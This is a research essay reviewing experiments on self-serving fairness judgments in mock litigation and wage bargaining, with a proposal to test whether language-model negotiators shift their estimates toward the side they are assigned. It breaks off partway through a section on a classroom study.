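# Testing whether language-model negotiators judge fairness in favour of their assigned side: role timing and role reversal

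## The litigation experiment and how a self-serving shift is measured

Self-serving bias is the tendency of people to judge facts, merits and fairness in ways that suit their own interests. Psychologists have found it among football fans counting fouls and spouses estimating their share of the housework. In the early 1990s a group of economists, psychologists and lawyers began to test whether it also explains why people often fail to reach agreements that would benefit them both. They mainly used a mock lawsuit in which participants drew a side at random, read the same case file, and stated in private what a fair settlement would be. Researchers can use the same procedure to test whether a language model's estimate of a fair settlement depends on the side its instructions assign.

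### The case file

In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues gave 80 undergraduates and 80 law students the same 27 pages about a dispute taken from a real Texas case. A motorcyclist named Jones (the plaintiff) sues a driver named Johnson (the defendant) for $100,000 after a collision. Participants knew that the other side had identical pages and that a judge had read them and set an award, but they did not know the amount, which was $30,560.

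(Was there really a judge? Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, who reused the file a quarter of a century later, write that the "judge" was an expert in civil litigation who put a value on the case. The original team's own account speaks of a judge. It makes little difference, since the method depends on how far apart the two sides' answers lie and not on how close either comes to $30,560.)

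The file is ambiguous about both fault and damages. The crash happened in a split second at an intersection with poor sight lines, and no witness saw it. Johnson admits to drinking earlier in the day, but the evidence conflicts on whether it impaired his driving. Jones may have entered the intersection carelessly, and under Texas law he gets nothing if his own negligence exceeded Johnson's. His claim for pain and suffering looks high against the medical records. The researchers wanted an ambiguous case because they expected a simple, stylised dispute to leave the two sides too little room to interpret it differently.

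Each plaintiff then paired with a defendant and had half an hour to agree on a settlement, a payment that ends the case without a trial. If they reached an impasse, meaning they failed to agree, the plaintiff received the judge's award and the parties had to pay legal costs. Participants negotiated over small amounts of real money. According to McAdams's (1998) survey of the early experiments in law and economics, the defendant started with $10 and gave up $1 for every $10,000 that went to the plaintiff.

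An impasse here is puzzling because settling would save both sides the cost of a trial. Suppose a trial would cost each side $5,000 and both expect the judge to award $30,000. The plaintiff does better by accepting anything above $25,000, and the defendant does better by paying anything below $35,000, so any settlement between those figures suits both. That range disappears only if the plaintiff expects an award at least $10,000 higher than the defendant does, which is the sum of their costs. Two legal scholars, George Priest and Benjamin Klein, had proposed that this happens by chance, when random errors in the two sides' estimates of the award are far apart. If so, plaintiffs should not, on average, expect higher awards than defendants do.

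### Two private questions

Before bargaining, each participant wrote down two numbers. The award prediction was their best guess at what the judge had awarded. The fairness estimate was the amount they thought Jones should receive in a fair out-of-court settlement, "from the vantage point of a neutral third party". The reliability of these numbers depends on how the experimenters asked for them.

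The experimenters told participants that the other side would not see their answers. Otherwise, a plaintiff who hoped for $40,000 might sensibly say that $60,000 was fair in order to bargain for more.

They also paid participants for accuracy, at least in predicting the award. Anyone whose prediction fell within $5,000 of the hidden figure earned an extra dollar, so a participant who wrote down a large number just to play the loyal plaintiff risked losing it. Stark and Milyavsky call the dollar largely symbolic, which seems fair, but larger sums may not reduce the bias much more. They cite an experiment by Engel and Glöckner in which students acted as prosecutor or defence counsel in a simulated criminal case. An offer of 100 euros for accurately predicting the ruling failed to reduce the bias.

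Experimenters can't reward participants for an accurate fairness estimate, because nobody knows the right answer. This leaves the estimate more exposed to demand effects, in which participants do what they think the experimenter expects. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) ran the same case with 98 MBA students in *Creating Convergence*. They concede that people who think litigants are biased might work that bias into their role playing, but reply that real stakes, here course grades, keep participants focused on getting a good deal. This answers the concern only partly, because the stakes depended on the bargaining and the prediction, and participants earned nothing for the fairness estimate.

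The phrase about a neutral third party affects what a difference between the sides can prove. Without it, a plaintiff might take "fair" to mean the sum that would leave Jones content, and a defendant might take it to mean the sum Johnson could pay without resentment. Their numbers would then differ only because they had answered different questions. The phrase has both sides answer the same question from the same standpoint. Stark and Milyavsky object that this wording conflates what a detached observer would say with what the respondent finds just, and their own version asked what would be fair "irrespective of the judge's award".

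### Hours, wages and teachers' salaries

The idea of comparing what two sides find fair is older than the mock lawsuit. In 1979 the psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis gave people a questionnaire about two workers who had done the same task, one for 7 hours and the other for 10. The 7-hour worker had received $25, and respondents were asked how much the 10-hour worker should get. Those who imagined that they had worked the 10 hours said $35.24 on average. Those who imagined that the other person had done so said $30.29, which is $4.95 less.

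Under two ordinary rules of fairness, the 10-hour worker would get $35.71 (hourly pay) or $25 (equal pay), with a midpoint of $30.36. The average from people who stood to gain from hourly pay was almost exactly the hourly figure, while the average from those who stood to lose was about halfway between the two rules. Neither average looks absurd, but averages can hide a mixture of answers, so we can infer little from them about how any one respondent reasoned.

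Messick and Sentis used hypothetical situations with no negotiation. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had 42 MBA students negotiate a wage at a small steel firm, half as the union and half as management, from an identical five-page description. Each student first wrote down a fair wage from a neutral third party's viewpoint, knowing that the opponent would not see it and that it would not affect the course grade. The union side averaged $10.61 and the management side $10.46. Each dollar on the wage was worth $4 million to the union and cost the firm $5 million, so the 15-cent gap was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to the firm. Pairs who disagreed more about the fair wage also had longer strikes. On the fitted line, a strike lasted 5.4 days when a pair had no disagreement and about two days longer for each 15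 cents of disagreement, though this slope is a rough estimate because there were only 21 pairs.

In a larger experiment, 180 people bargained over a teacher's salary between $24,000 and $26,000. Half named a fair salary before negotiating and half named one afterwards. Among those asked before, people in the teachers' role named $25,250 on average and people in the school board's role $24,895, a difference of about $355. Among those asked afterwards, the difference was $170. Only the early answers predicted how long the pair would take to settle, with a correlation of 0.50 against 0.07 for the late ones. This is a good reason to ask before the bargaining starts, since offers and concessions change what people find fair.

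The salary experiment also varied how much the negotiators knew. Some pairs got a page of background that a separate group of readers had judged to favour neither side. This did not bring the parties together. It raised the salary the teachers' side considered fair from $25,122 to $25,273 and made no significant difference to the board's figure. People also recalled more facts in favour of their own side (4.2 on average) than in favour of the other (3.5).

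### The side gap

The litigation experiment turns all this into one number. The side gap is the average estimate given from the plaintiff's side minus the average given from the defendant's side, on identical facts:

side gap = P − D

where P is the plaintiffs' average and D is the defendants' average. There is one side gap for fairness estimates and another for award predictions. A plaintiff gains from a high figure and a defendant from a low one, so a positive gap is what self-serving judgment would produce. A self-serving shift is the movement of an estimate towards the interest of the assigned side, up for plaintiffs and down for defendants. If N stands for the average that people with no side would give, the gap is the sum of the two shifts, (P − N) + (N − D). The 1993 study reported P and D without an N, so it measured the sum and could not divide it.

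Plaintiffs in that study predicted an award $14,527 higher than defendants did, and their fairness estimates were $17,709 higher, more than half of the award itself. The random error that Priest and Klein assumed would not produce these gaps, because it would average out. The disagreement over fairness predicted impasse slightly better than the disagreement over the award, and the size of the legal costs made no significant difference to how often people settled. This makes sense if many bargainers refused to accept a figure they thought unfair, but it would be odd if they cared only about money.

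Individual answers still varied a great deal. Stark and Milyavsky put the 1993 fairness gap at 0.53 standard deviations, which implies that a typical participant's answer was about $33,000 from their own side's average. Many plaintiffs must therefore have named lower figures than many defendants. Because the gap is a difference between groups, a single plaintiff and defendant provide very little evidence about it.

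The difference also has to keep its sign, because averaging the absolute differences within pairs would give a positive number even for unbiased people, whose guesses still vary. Babcock and colleagues use the signed difference because a plaintiff who expects $50,000 less than the defendant should find it easy to settle, while one who expects $50,000 more should not. In their data, award predictions differed by an average of $6,562 in the 39 pairs who settled and $41,800 in the 10 pairs who reached an impasse.

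Stark and Milyavsky gave the case to 468 law students, cast them as the lawyers instead of the parties, and raised every sum by half to allow for inflation. Among students who got no corrective instructions, the fairness gap was $16,351 and the prediction gap was $8,172, which was borderline statistically significant. In standard deviations, the fairness gap was about the same as in 1993 (0.49 against 0.53), but as a share of the sum claimed, it fell from about 18 percent to 11 percent. The prediction gap shrank by either measure. Stark and Milyavsky had raised the prize for accuracy to as much as $100, but they had also changed the role and the setting, so the decline cannot be attributed to the prize.

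These results don't show whether the gap causes impasse or how a role produces the gap. To investigate both questions, the original team ran a further experiment in 1995, in which settlement was less common when people learned their side before reading the file. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) found a much smaller effect in the same direction.

### Does a gap show that anyone is wrong?

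The gap of $17,709 is hard to call a bias because no one knows the correct value of Jones's claim. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, a study of law students who argued a case in class, addresses this problem for predictions. The true chances of each outcome are the same for both sides, so if two groups with the same information make systematically different predictions, at least one group must be wrong.

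The algebra is short. Let T be the correct figure, known or not. Then

P − D = (P − T) − (D − T)

and T cancels. If the left side is not zero, the plaintiffs' error and the defendants' error cannot both be zero. Random assignment supplies the other half of the argument. Practising lawyers choose their clients, so a plaintiff's lawyer who thinks well of plaintiffs' claims may have held that view before taking the case. When chance assigns the side, the two groups start out alike on average, and the side itself must have made the difference.

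We cannot tell from this argument which group is wrong. Suppose the correct figure is $30,000 and the gap is $15,000. Plaintiffs at $45,000 and defendants at $30,000 would produce that gap, and so would plaintiffs at $25,000 and defendants at $10,000. In the second case both groups are too low, but the plaintiffs are more accurate. Spamann makes the same point, noting that a role can offset some other bias and bring one side closer to the truth.

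Award predictions fit this argument well. Fairness estimates may not, because the argument holds only if T exists and is a single number. Messick and Sentis's two pay rules suggest otherwise, and Thompson and Loewenstein describe a clearer example, an experiment by Roth and Murnighan in which two players divided 100 lottery tickets. One player could win $20 and the other only $5. The $20 player argued for 50 tickets each. The $5 player argued for an 80–20 split, which gives both the same expected winnings of $4. Each player chose the rule that favoured them, but both rules are reasonable. If $25,000 and $40,000 are both fair outcomes for Jones, then neither a defendant who names $25,000 nor a plaintiff who names $40,000 is mistaken.

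More of the argument holds than one might expect, depending on how the question is worded. A participant who has to say what a neutral third party would find fair is making something close to a prediction. Neutral readers of the file would give some average answer, and that average can serve as T. Stark and Milyavsky instead ask what the respondent finds fair, which provides no such T, so a gap in their data could consist entirely of sincere and defensible opinions.

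Even then, the gap is a problem, because a random draw decided who would speak for Jones and that draw has no bearing on what Jones deserves. If people picked from a range of fair figures without regard to their side, there would be no gap on average. An advocate may be entitled to argue for the most favourable figure in the range when speaking to the other side, but these participants were answering in private. A gap in fairness estimates therefore supports the claim that the assigned side moved the answer, but not the stronger claim that either answer was unfair.

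### The same experiment with a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. It divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is, given all the tokens so far. It then picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats.

The prompt is the text given to a model to continue. In most chat products it includes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the developer places before the user's messages. An experimenter who wants the model to act for the plaintiff can write "you represent Jones" in the system prompt or in a later message, before or after the case file. The context is all the text available to the model at a given moment, including the system prompt, the case file, the messages so far and the model's own earlier replies. A 27-page file would take up perhaps 15,000 tokens of context,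 which current models handle easily.

Nothing passes from one context to another unless a developer adds memory. An experimenter can therefore ask a model for a fairness estimate from Jones's side, then open a fresh context and ask the same model the same question from Johnson's side. A student who switched sides would already have read the file.

The program usually draws each token at random according to the computed probabilities, so the same prompt may produce $35,000 on one run and $42,000 on the next. The remedy is to run each prompt many times and compare the averages. A thousand runs give a very precise average for one prompt. It is easy to read too much into that precision, because the runs all come from one model and one wording, whereas the 1993 experiment used 160 different students.

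A negotiating agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that passes each offer to the other agent's context, counts the rounds, and stops at a settlement or an impasse. The two agents may run on the same model in separate contexts. A fairness estimate is private if it never enters the opponent's context. It stays in the agent's own context, where it might influence later offers, unless the experimenter asks for the estimate in a copy of the context and then discards the copy.

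Paying for accuracy has no obvious equivalent for language models, since a dollar promised in a prompt is only more text. The role is also assigned through text, which makes demand effects harder to rule out than they were with students. A student assigned to the plaintiff still has their own view of the case, but a model told to represent Jones may give a high figure simply because it is following an instruction to be partisan.

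## The view that a role biases how the facts are read

A role could produce a side gap by changing how participants read the facts, so that a plaintiff and a defendant finish the same 27 pages with different ideas of what happened at the intersection. Or it could leave the reading unchanged and affect the answer only when a participant has to name a figure. The researchers who ran the litigation experiments argued for biased reading. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), reviewing that work in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, trace the bias to "selective evaluation of information".

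The idea comes from psychological research on motivated reasoning, the tendency to reason towards a conclusion one wants to reach. According to Landeo's (2014) review of litigation experiments, *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, people who do this use ordinary memory and inference but attend to only some of the available information, and their motives influence which part.

The conflicting evidence about Johnson's drinking can easily be read in either side's favour. Someone reading as Jones may decide that drinking caused the crash and give little attention to the doubts. Someone reading as Johnson may think the doubts are reason enough to disregard the drinking. Neither has invented anything, but they then judge what settlement is fair from slightly different accounts of the accident.

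### Moving the role to the end

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and the behavioural economist Colin Camerer tested this by changing when participants learned their side. The participants were graduate students, including law and public policy students, and they got the same case file and the same two private questions as in 1993. One group learned their roles, read the file, gave both estimates and then bargained, an order this report calls role-first. The other group read the file and gave both estimates before learning their roles, then bargained immediately. This report calls that order role-after-judging.

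The team expected the late group to settle more often. According to Autor's (2006) MIT lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, they reasoned that it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it.

The 1993 study could not show whether biased judgments cause impasse. Pairs whose judgments differed more settled less often, but stubbornness could also explain this, since stubborn people might both write down extreme figures and refuse to compromise. If the experimenters decide at random who learns the role early, stubborn people should be about equally common in both groups, so any difference in settlement beyond chance must come from the timing.

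### Six rounds of sealed bids

The two sides bargained in six five-minute rounds, in which they could talk face to face. At the end of each round, each side submitted a sealed bid. If the defendant's offer was at least as high as the plaintiff's demand, the case settled at the midpoint, so a demand of $34,000 and an offer of $40,000 would give a settlement of $37,000. If the offer was lower, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and the next round began. If the sixth round ended without a settlement, the defendant had to pay the judge's award of $30,560, and each side's fees totaled $25,000.

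At $1 for every $10,000, if a pair never settled, the plaintiff ended up with 56 cents ($3.06 less $2.50) and the defendant with $4.44 of the original $10. Any first-round settlement between $5,560 and $55,560 would have left both better off.

(Six failed rounds cost five fees, which looks like a slip but isn't. Babcock and colleagues, who used the same case and bargaining rules in their 1997 study, report average legal costs of $27,308 per pair in the control group. That figure comes out to the dollar if the sixth failure is free, and not if it costs another $5,000 a side.)

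### What early roles did to settlement

McAdams reports that 94 percent of pairs settled when they learned their roles after judging the case, against 72 percent when they learned their roles before reading it. Pairs who learned their roles first also took longer to settle, according to Landeo. Plaintiffs and defendants differed in their fairness estimates and award predictions only when they had learned their roles first.

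The comparison of estimates is less informative than it seems, because the late group gave its estimates before roles were assigned. Its "plaintiffs" and "defendants" were therefore two random halves of one set of readers, and their side gap had to be close to zero on average, whether or not roles bias anyone. A gap near zero confirms that the random draw worked. The group's average estimate can also serve as N, the figure that readers name when they have no side, which is missing from the 1993 study.

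The settlement rates are much better evidence. Both groups had roles by the time they bargained, under the same rules and for the same money. The 6 percent of late pairs who failed to settle give a rough idea of how often ordinary hard bargaining and chance disagreement, the explanation that Priest and Klein favoured, end in impasse. The impasse rate in the role-first group was 22 percentage points higher, and that difference needs another explanation.

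### When money alone explains an impasse

One candidate is that early roles made the two sides expect different awards, and that each then preferred a trial for plain financial reasons. As in the earlier example with trial costs of $5,000 a side, no settlement suits both once their prediction gap exceeds their combined costs. Let A be the award that the plaintiff expects, B the award that the defendant expects, and C the further fees that each side would pay by holding out to the end. Settlement should then fail on money alone if

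A − B > 2C

Landeo attributes this condition to a 1982 model by the economist Steven Shavell, which assumes that people don't mind risk. People who dislike risk will give up something to avoid a trial, so it should take an even larger gap to keep them from settling.

In these experiments C shrinks as the rounds go by, because the fees already paid are gone whatever happens next.

| Round | Further fees per side if the pair never settles | Prediction gap above which no settlement suits both |
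|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 3 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 5 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 6 | $0 | $0 |

In the 1997 control group, 26 pairs learned their roles first and bargained without any help. The average prediction gap was $21,783, and 35 percent of the pairs failed to settle. Money could explain these failures, because the average gap is above the threshold for round four, though well below the opening threshold of $50,000. A pair with that gap could have settled to mutual advantage in the first three rounds, but after that each side would have expected to do better in front of the judge.

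The timing of the settlements fits this fairly well, because pairs tended to settle early or not at all. The pairs took 4.08 rounds on average, counting each failure as seven. Nine pairs failed, so the 17 that settled must have averaged only about two and a half rounds.

Across the whole 1997 study, the 10 pairs that failed to settle, one of them after a corrective instruction, had a much larger average gap of $41,800. At that gap, an $8,200 range of settlements suited both sides in round one, and none did from round two onwards. Because $41,800 is an average, some of the 10 pairs must have had smaller gaps and more time to settle.

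This leaves less for fairness to explain than a comparison with $50,000 would suggest. Once a pair with a large gap has wasted a round or two, money alone explains the impasse, but it doesn't explain the wasted rounds. A plaintiff who thinks $45,000 is fair may turn down $35,000 in round one because the offer feels like an insult, even though a trial would probably leave them with less after fees. A bluffing plaintiff would turn it down too, since the case settles at the midpoint, each side gains by shading its bid, and neither knows what award the other expects. These two plaintiffs would look the same in the 1997 figures.

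The more direct evidence that fairness matters comes from the 1993 study, where disagreement over fairness was the slightly better predictor of impasse and legal costs made no significant difference. McAdams suggests that people judged fairness only on the merits of the case, which legal costs do not change. McAdams offers this as a possible explanation for an earlier experiment by Linda Stanley and Don Coursey, in which a coloured chip drawn from an urn decided the "trial" and higher costs also failed to produce more settlements. But an urn draw has no merits to judge, so at least some of this indifference to costs must have another source, which somewhat weakens the argument. A slightly better predictor is also weak support for a theory. Fairness probably matters in these negotiations, but the experiments give only a rough idea of how much.

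### Sixteen arguments

The settlement rates show that learning a role early makes settlement less likely, but they don't show why. For evidence of the mechanism, the team asked each participant after the bargaining to rate how important a judge would consider 16 arguments, eight favouring the plaintiff and eight favouring the defendant, from 0 ("no importance") to 10 ("extreme importance"). If a role biases how participants read the facts, plaintiffs should rate Jones's arguments higher than defendants do, and Johnson's arguments lower.

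Landeo reports that this difference between the sides was larger in the role-first group. The difference also fits the team's 1993 study, in which, according to Stark and Milyavsky, each side recalled more arguments for its own position and expected a judge or jury to find those arguments superior.

The ratings are the experiment's best evidence for biased reading. The late group had no side when it made its estimates, but by the time of the ratings everyone had a role and had argued for it for up to half an hour. If all that mattered was having a side when answering, both groups' ratings should have favoured their own sides equally. The late group favoured its side less, which suggests that the view of the file it had formed without a side still influenced its ratings.

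This result has other possible explanations, though. Role-first pairs bargained for longer and failed to agree more often, and people who have just paid $25,000 in pretend legal fees because an opponent wouldn't concede may think less of that opponent's arguments. The late group had also written down a neutral figure before the draw, and people like to stay consistent with what they have written.

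Autor points out that in the original data, the timing of the role no longer seems to matter for settlement once the analysis controls for differences in how the two sides perceived the case. One would expect this if an early role affected settlement only by changing perceptions, but also if failed bargaining changed some of the perceptions.

### More facts, and a list of weaknesses

If people tilt the facts as they read, giving them more to read might make agreement harder. The 1995 team drew this conclusion, and McAdams remarks that it runs contrary to most analyses of settlement, in which information helps by shrinking both sides' errors. Information did help in the urn experiment, where bargainers who had sampled more chips settled more often. This may be because a chip, unlike testimony about a split-second collision, can be read only one way. The 1995 experiment offers little direct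 support for the conclusion, because it varied when people learned their role, not how much they read. The closest thing to a test is Thompson and Loewenstein's teacher-salary experiment, where a page of balanced background did not bring the parties together.

More research exists on what happens when people go back over the facts. In the 1997 study, after 23 pairs had learned their roles and read the file, the researchers warned them that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and asked them to list those weaknesses. Their average prediction gap was $4,676, compared with $21,783 for pairs without this instruction, and only one of the 23 pairs failed to settle. Babcock and colleagues conclude that people neglect or discount unwelcome evidence unless they consciously focus on it.

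This result limits what "biased reading" can mean. The participants had read the file as plaintiffs and defendants, so any effect of an early role on their reading had already happened when they were asked to list the unwelcome facts. If the role had kept them from registering those facts, the request should have had little effect. The facts must still have been available to them, and the role must have affected how much weight they gave them. This is a weaker claim than saying that the two sides came away with different accounts of the accident.

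However, besides sending people back to the facts, the instruction told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than plaintiffs expect, and told defendants that awards are often higher than defendants expect. A plaintiff could therefore have lowered the prediction by, say, $10,000 without reconsidering the evidence. Earlier work by the same researchers weakens this objection, because it found that merely informing people about the bias changed neither its size nor the settlement rate. People who were told about the bias expected their opponent to be biased and seemed to think that they themselves were immune. But that earlier warning may not have told each side which way to adjust its prediction, so the objection stands in part.

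Stark and Milyavsky gave half of their law students a similar prompt. It reduced the bias in the students' award predictions, but the bias in their fairness estimates persisted. This counts somewhat against the view that a biased reading of the facts causes both biases, because a second look at the facts should then have reduced both. Fairness estimates may depend on something besides the facts, such as which rule of fairness a person prefers. The comparison with the 1997 study is imperfect, though, because the students took the role of lawyers and their fairness question left out the neutral third party.

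### A smaller effect in the laboratory

Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. As in the original, pairs who knew their roles before studying the case settled less often than pairs who learned them afterwards, but the difference was substantially smaller than the 22 points found in 1995. A Bayesian analysis gave most of the credibility to a null model, in which the timing of the role has no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless conclude that the replication succeeded.

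A Bayesian comparison can favour "no effect" even when a small effect is real, if the only alternative considered is a large one. The method compares how probable the new data would be under each of two models, and shifts belief towards the model that makes them more probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new study finds a difference of 6 points with a standard error of 8, and that the two models are "no effect" and "an effect of 22 points, as in the original". The result lies 0.75 standard errors from zero and 2 standard errors from 22. With a normal distribution, the data are then about 5.6 times as probable under "no effect", so someone who began with even odds would end up giving it a probability of about 85 percent. The most likely value is still 6 points, which neither model proposed.

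Hippel and Hoeppner explain their own result similarly, arguing that the null model does well because the effect is so much smaller in the highly controlled laboratory setting. Summarising another replication project, Hoeppner (2021) writes that such model comparisons aim to assess the joint credibility of the original and new results. On that approach, the Bayesian result bears on how far to trust a 22-point effect and does not by itself mean that the replication failed.

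Their other reason for calling the replication successful concerns the mechanism. They used causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of one thing on another into a part that runs through some intermediate step and a part that does not. Here the split is

effect of an early role on settlement = part through the weighing of arguments + everything else

and they found that the weighing of arguments completely mediated the effect, which means that the "everything else" term was not distinguishable from zero. This matches the pattern that Autor pointed out in the original data, and it is what the biased-reading view predicts.

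Complete mediation is weak evidence, though, when the effect being mediated is itself doubtful. The method also assumes that nothing else influences both how participants weigh the arguments and whether they settle, but stubbornness could easily influence both. Randomizing when people learn their roles doesn't rule this out, because how partisan they become afterwards isn't randomized. And if participants rate the arguments only after bargaining, as they did in 1995, a failed negotiation may cause more partisan ratings, rather than the reverse.

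"Successful" is therefore a fair description of the direction of the effect but a generous one of its size. Anyone planning a similar experiment should expect an effect much smaller than 22 points and recruit enough pairs, or run enough negotiations, to detect it.

### What the two groups cannot separate

Even if the original effect were as large as reported, the design would not show that the role worked by changing how people read the facts. People in the role-first group had a side both while they read and while they judged, whereas people in the late group had no side at either point. Suppose a role known during reading adds r to the side gap in the estimates, and a role known during judging adds j. The role-first group's gap is then r + j and the late group's is 0, so the comparison measures only the sum. A difference of $15,000 between the groups could come entirely from r, entirely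 from j, or from a mix of the two.

The late group learned their roles after reading the case materials and giving their estimates. McAdams, like many who describe the experiment, leaves out the estimates, so a reader could easily take the experiment as proof that reading without a side protects people from bias. The experiment had no group that read the file without a side and then named a fair figure after being assigned one.

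The settlement rates don't separate reading from judging either. Before they bargained, the late pairs had read the facts and judged them without a side, and had written down a figure. Any of these could have made them more likely to settle. The argument ratings suggest that reading is the cause, since the late group already had roles when it rated the arguments, but they don't rule out the written figure. To separate the effects of reading and judging, an experimenter has to assign the role after the reading and before the judgment.

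## The view that a role biases judgment even when it is learned late

Paese and Yonker (2001), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Egocentric Fairness Judgments in Negotiation*, pointed out that selective encoding, their term for biased reading, might have caused most of the bias in earlier experiments. To test this, they ran a simulated wage dispute and varied when the negotiators learned their role. Some learned it early enough for it to affect their reading. Others learned it after reading but before judging what was fair, an order called role-after-reading (case facts, role, estimate). The 1995 litigation experiment had no such group.

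Negotiators' judgments of a fair settlement favoured their own side most when they learned their role early. The bias was smaller, but still statistically significant, when they learned it too late for selective encoding.

Assigning the role after reading measures j, the amount a role adds to the side gap during judging, without including r, the amount it adds during reading. Paese and Yonker's results imply that both j and r are above zero.

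A significant j can still be small, and this is only one wage dispute. A role learned late could also have biased judgment in at least two ways. The negotiators may have chosen a rule of fairness that suited their side, as Messick and Sentis's respondents seem to have done when they had hardly any facts to misread. Or they may have remembered the facts selectively. Thompson and Loewenstein's negotiators recalled more facts in favour of their own side, which can happen when people search their memory selectively, even if they read the facts impartially.

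Demand effects are another concern. Someone who learns that they represent the union shortly before being asked to name a fair wage can easily guess what the experimenter is studying. This guessing may be more common in role-after-reading than in role-first, because participants learn their role closer to the question.

### A bias that outlasts the role

If people favour their side because they want it to win, they should stop favouring it when they no longer have a reason to. Engel and Glöckner (2012) tested this in *Role-Induced Bias in Court* with 149 students in Bonn, using a criminal case in which an employer accuses a man called Hans of stealing €5,200 from the office safe.

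The safe's clock shows that someone opened it at 7:14 one evening. A technician is "at least 95%" certain that he saw Hans rushing out of the accounts office at about 7:15, and a camera filmed a white car of the same make as Hans's leaving at 7:17. Yet a manager saw Hans at 8:00 at a school across town, 45 to 50 minutes away at that hour. Even if the drive took only 45 minutes, the white car would have arrived at 8:02, and Hans had also changed his clothes.

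Half the students played prosecution interns and half played defence interns. They read the evidence, spent 20 minutes sketching a pleading for their side, and then predicted how real judges would rule. A correct prediction earned €5, and nothing else they did affected their pay. The experimenters had asked four regional court judges about the case, and three would have convicted. Of the prosecution interns, 64 percent predicted a conviction, compared with 50 percent of the defence interns. On average, the prosecution interns put the probability of Hans's guilt at 66 percent, and the defence interns put it at 50 percent.

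A second experiment, with 92 students, raised the bonus to €100, and the difference stayed about the same, at 56 percent against 40 percent. Engel and Glöckner paid the bonus in only one case out of ten, so a correct prediction was worth €10 on average. The larger bonus did make the students take longer to answer, about 40 seconds instead of 20 to 28.

The statistical evidence is weak. Engel and Glöckner used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the expected direction, and got p-values of 0.039 in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second. The second fell below 0.05 only when they excluded seven students whose prediction differed from the verdict they themselves would have given. Excluding people based on answers that their role may already have influenced can bias a comparison between roles. Still, the two experiments produced nearly the same difference, which is stronger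 evidence than either p-value.

A third experiment, with only 29 students, added a plea bargain. Prosecution interns named the smallest fine they would accept and defence interns the largest they would pay, and if the two ranges overlapped, the midpoint became the sentence. The prosecution side asked for 70 days' income on average and the defence side offered 18. Engel and Glöckner regard this as strong evidence of bias, arguing that exaggerating could only hurt the side a student represented. But under the midpoint rule, exaggerating could also help that side, because a more extreme figure moved the midpoint in its favour as long as the ranges still overlapped.

 

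A midpoint rule rewards each side for shifting its figure slightly in its own favour, and half of the defence interns refused to make a deal. The two sides' predictions hardly differed. Six of the 13 prosecution interns and six of the 16 defence interns expected a conviction.

All these students knew their role before they read the evidence. The experiments therefore support the claim that a role's effect outlasts the reason for it, but they leave open whether a role learned late has an effect. The students had handed in their pleadings before they made their predictions, but the prediction screen included no notice that they were no longer interns.

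### Evidence that moves towards the conclusion

Engel and Glöckner explain the lasting effect with a theory of how people reach a conclusion from conflicting evidence. In this theory, pieces of evidence and possible conclusions are points in a network. Evidence strengthens or weakens conclusions, and the leading conclusion in turn strengthens the evidence that fits it and weakens the evidence that doesn't. This continues until the network settles on one consistent story. Psychologists call the resulting change in how people rate the evidence a coherence shift, and people are usually unaware of it.

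An example with invented numbers shows why a role's effect would last after the role ends. Suppose the evidence for guilt and the evidence for innocence each weigh 10, and working for the prosecution adds 1 to guilt, putting it ahead 11 to 10. Because guilt is ahead, the evidence for it then gains 1 and the evidence for innocence loses 1. When the student hands in the pleading and the 1 added by the role disappears, guilt is still ahead 11 to 9.

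To measure such shifts, Engel and Glöckner had the students rate similar evidence in short stories about everyday life, on a scale from −500 to 500, before they heard of Hans. In one story, the students rated how far to trust a bystander who was 95 percent confident of having recognised someone bringing flowers to a colleague. They rated the evidence again after predicting the verdict. In the first experiment, prosecution interns marked down the evidence for innocence by 125 points and barely changed their ratings of the evidence for guilt. Defence interns marked down the evidence for guilt by 55 points and the evidence for innocence by 16. The interns mostly discounted the other side's evidence and did little to inflate their own.

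The computer also recorded which documents each student reopened while drafting. Students who looked more often at incriminating documents were more likely to predict a conviction, but this did not account for the effect of the role. That counts against the version of the biased-reading view in which people seek out material that helps their side, but they may still interpret the same material differently.

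The effect of the role on the prediction disappeared once Engel and Glöckner controlled for the coherence shifts. This is weaker support than it appears, because the students rated the evidence after making the prediction. According to the theory, conclusions change how people judge the evidence, so the ratings could as easily be a result of the prediction as a cause of it.

Other experiments support the backward influence more directly. Simon, Snow and Read (2004), in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, used the legal case that Engel and Glöckner adapted, and found that when participants changed their preferred decision, their evaluation of the facts changed to match. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which one piece of information favouring one side shifted people's views on other points in the case, including points unrelated to that information.

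The theory predicts that a role learned after reading will have less effect than one learned before, and that most of the effect will fall on readers who had not made up their minds. A neutral reader of Hans's case may already have settled on innocence, with the evidence at 9 for guilt and 11 for innocence. A role that adds 1 to guilt leaves that conclusion in place, but a role that adds 3 reverses it, and the reader's view of the evidence then changes to fit the new conclusion without any rereading.

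### Five days in role, or under an hour

Spamann's classroom experiment used a question of law, where there are few disputed facts to misread. Over six semesters, 391 law students at two American law schools argued an insider-trading case, *U.S. v. Newman*, in groups of three. One student represented the petitioner (the government), one the respondent (the trader), and one played a Supreme Court justice. After the argument, each predicted in an anonymous survey which side would win.

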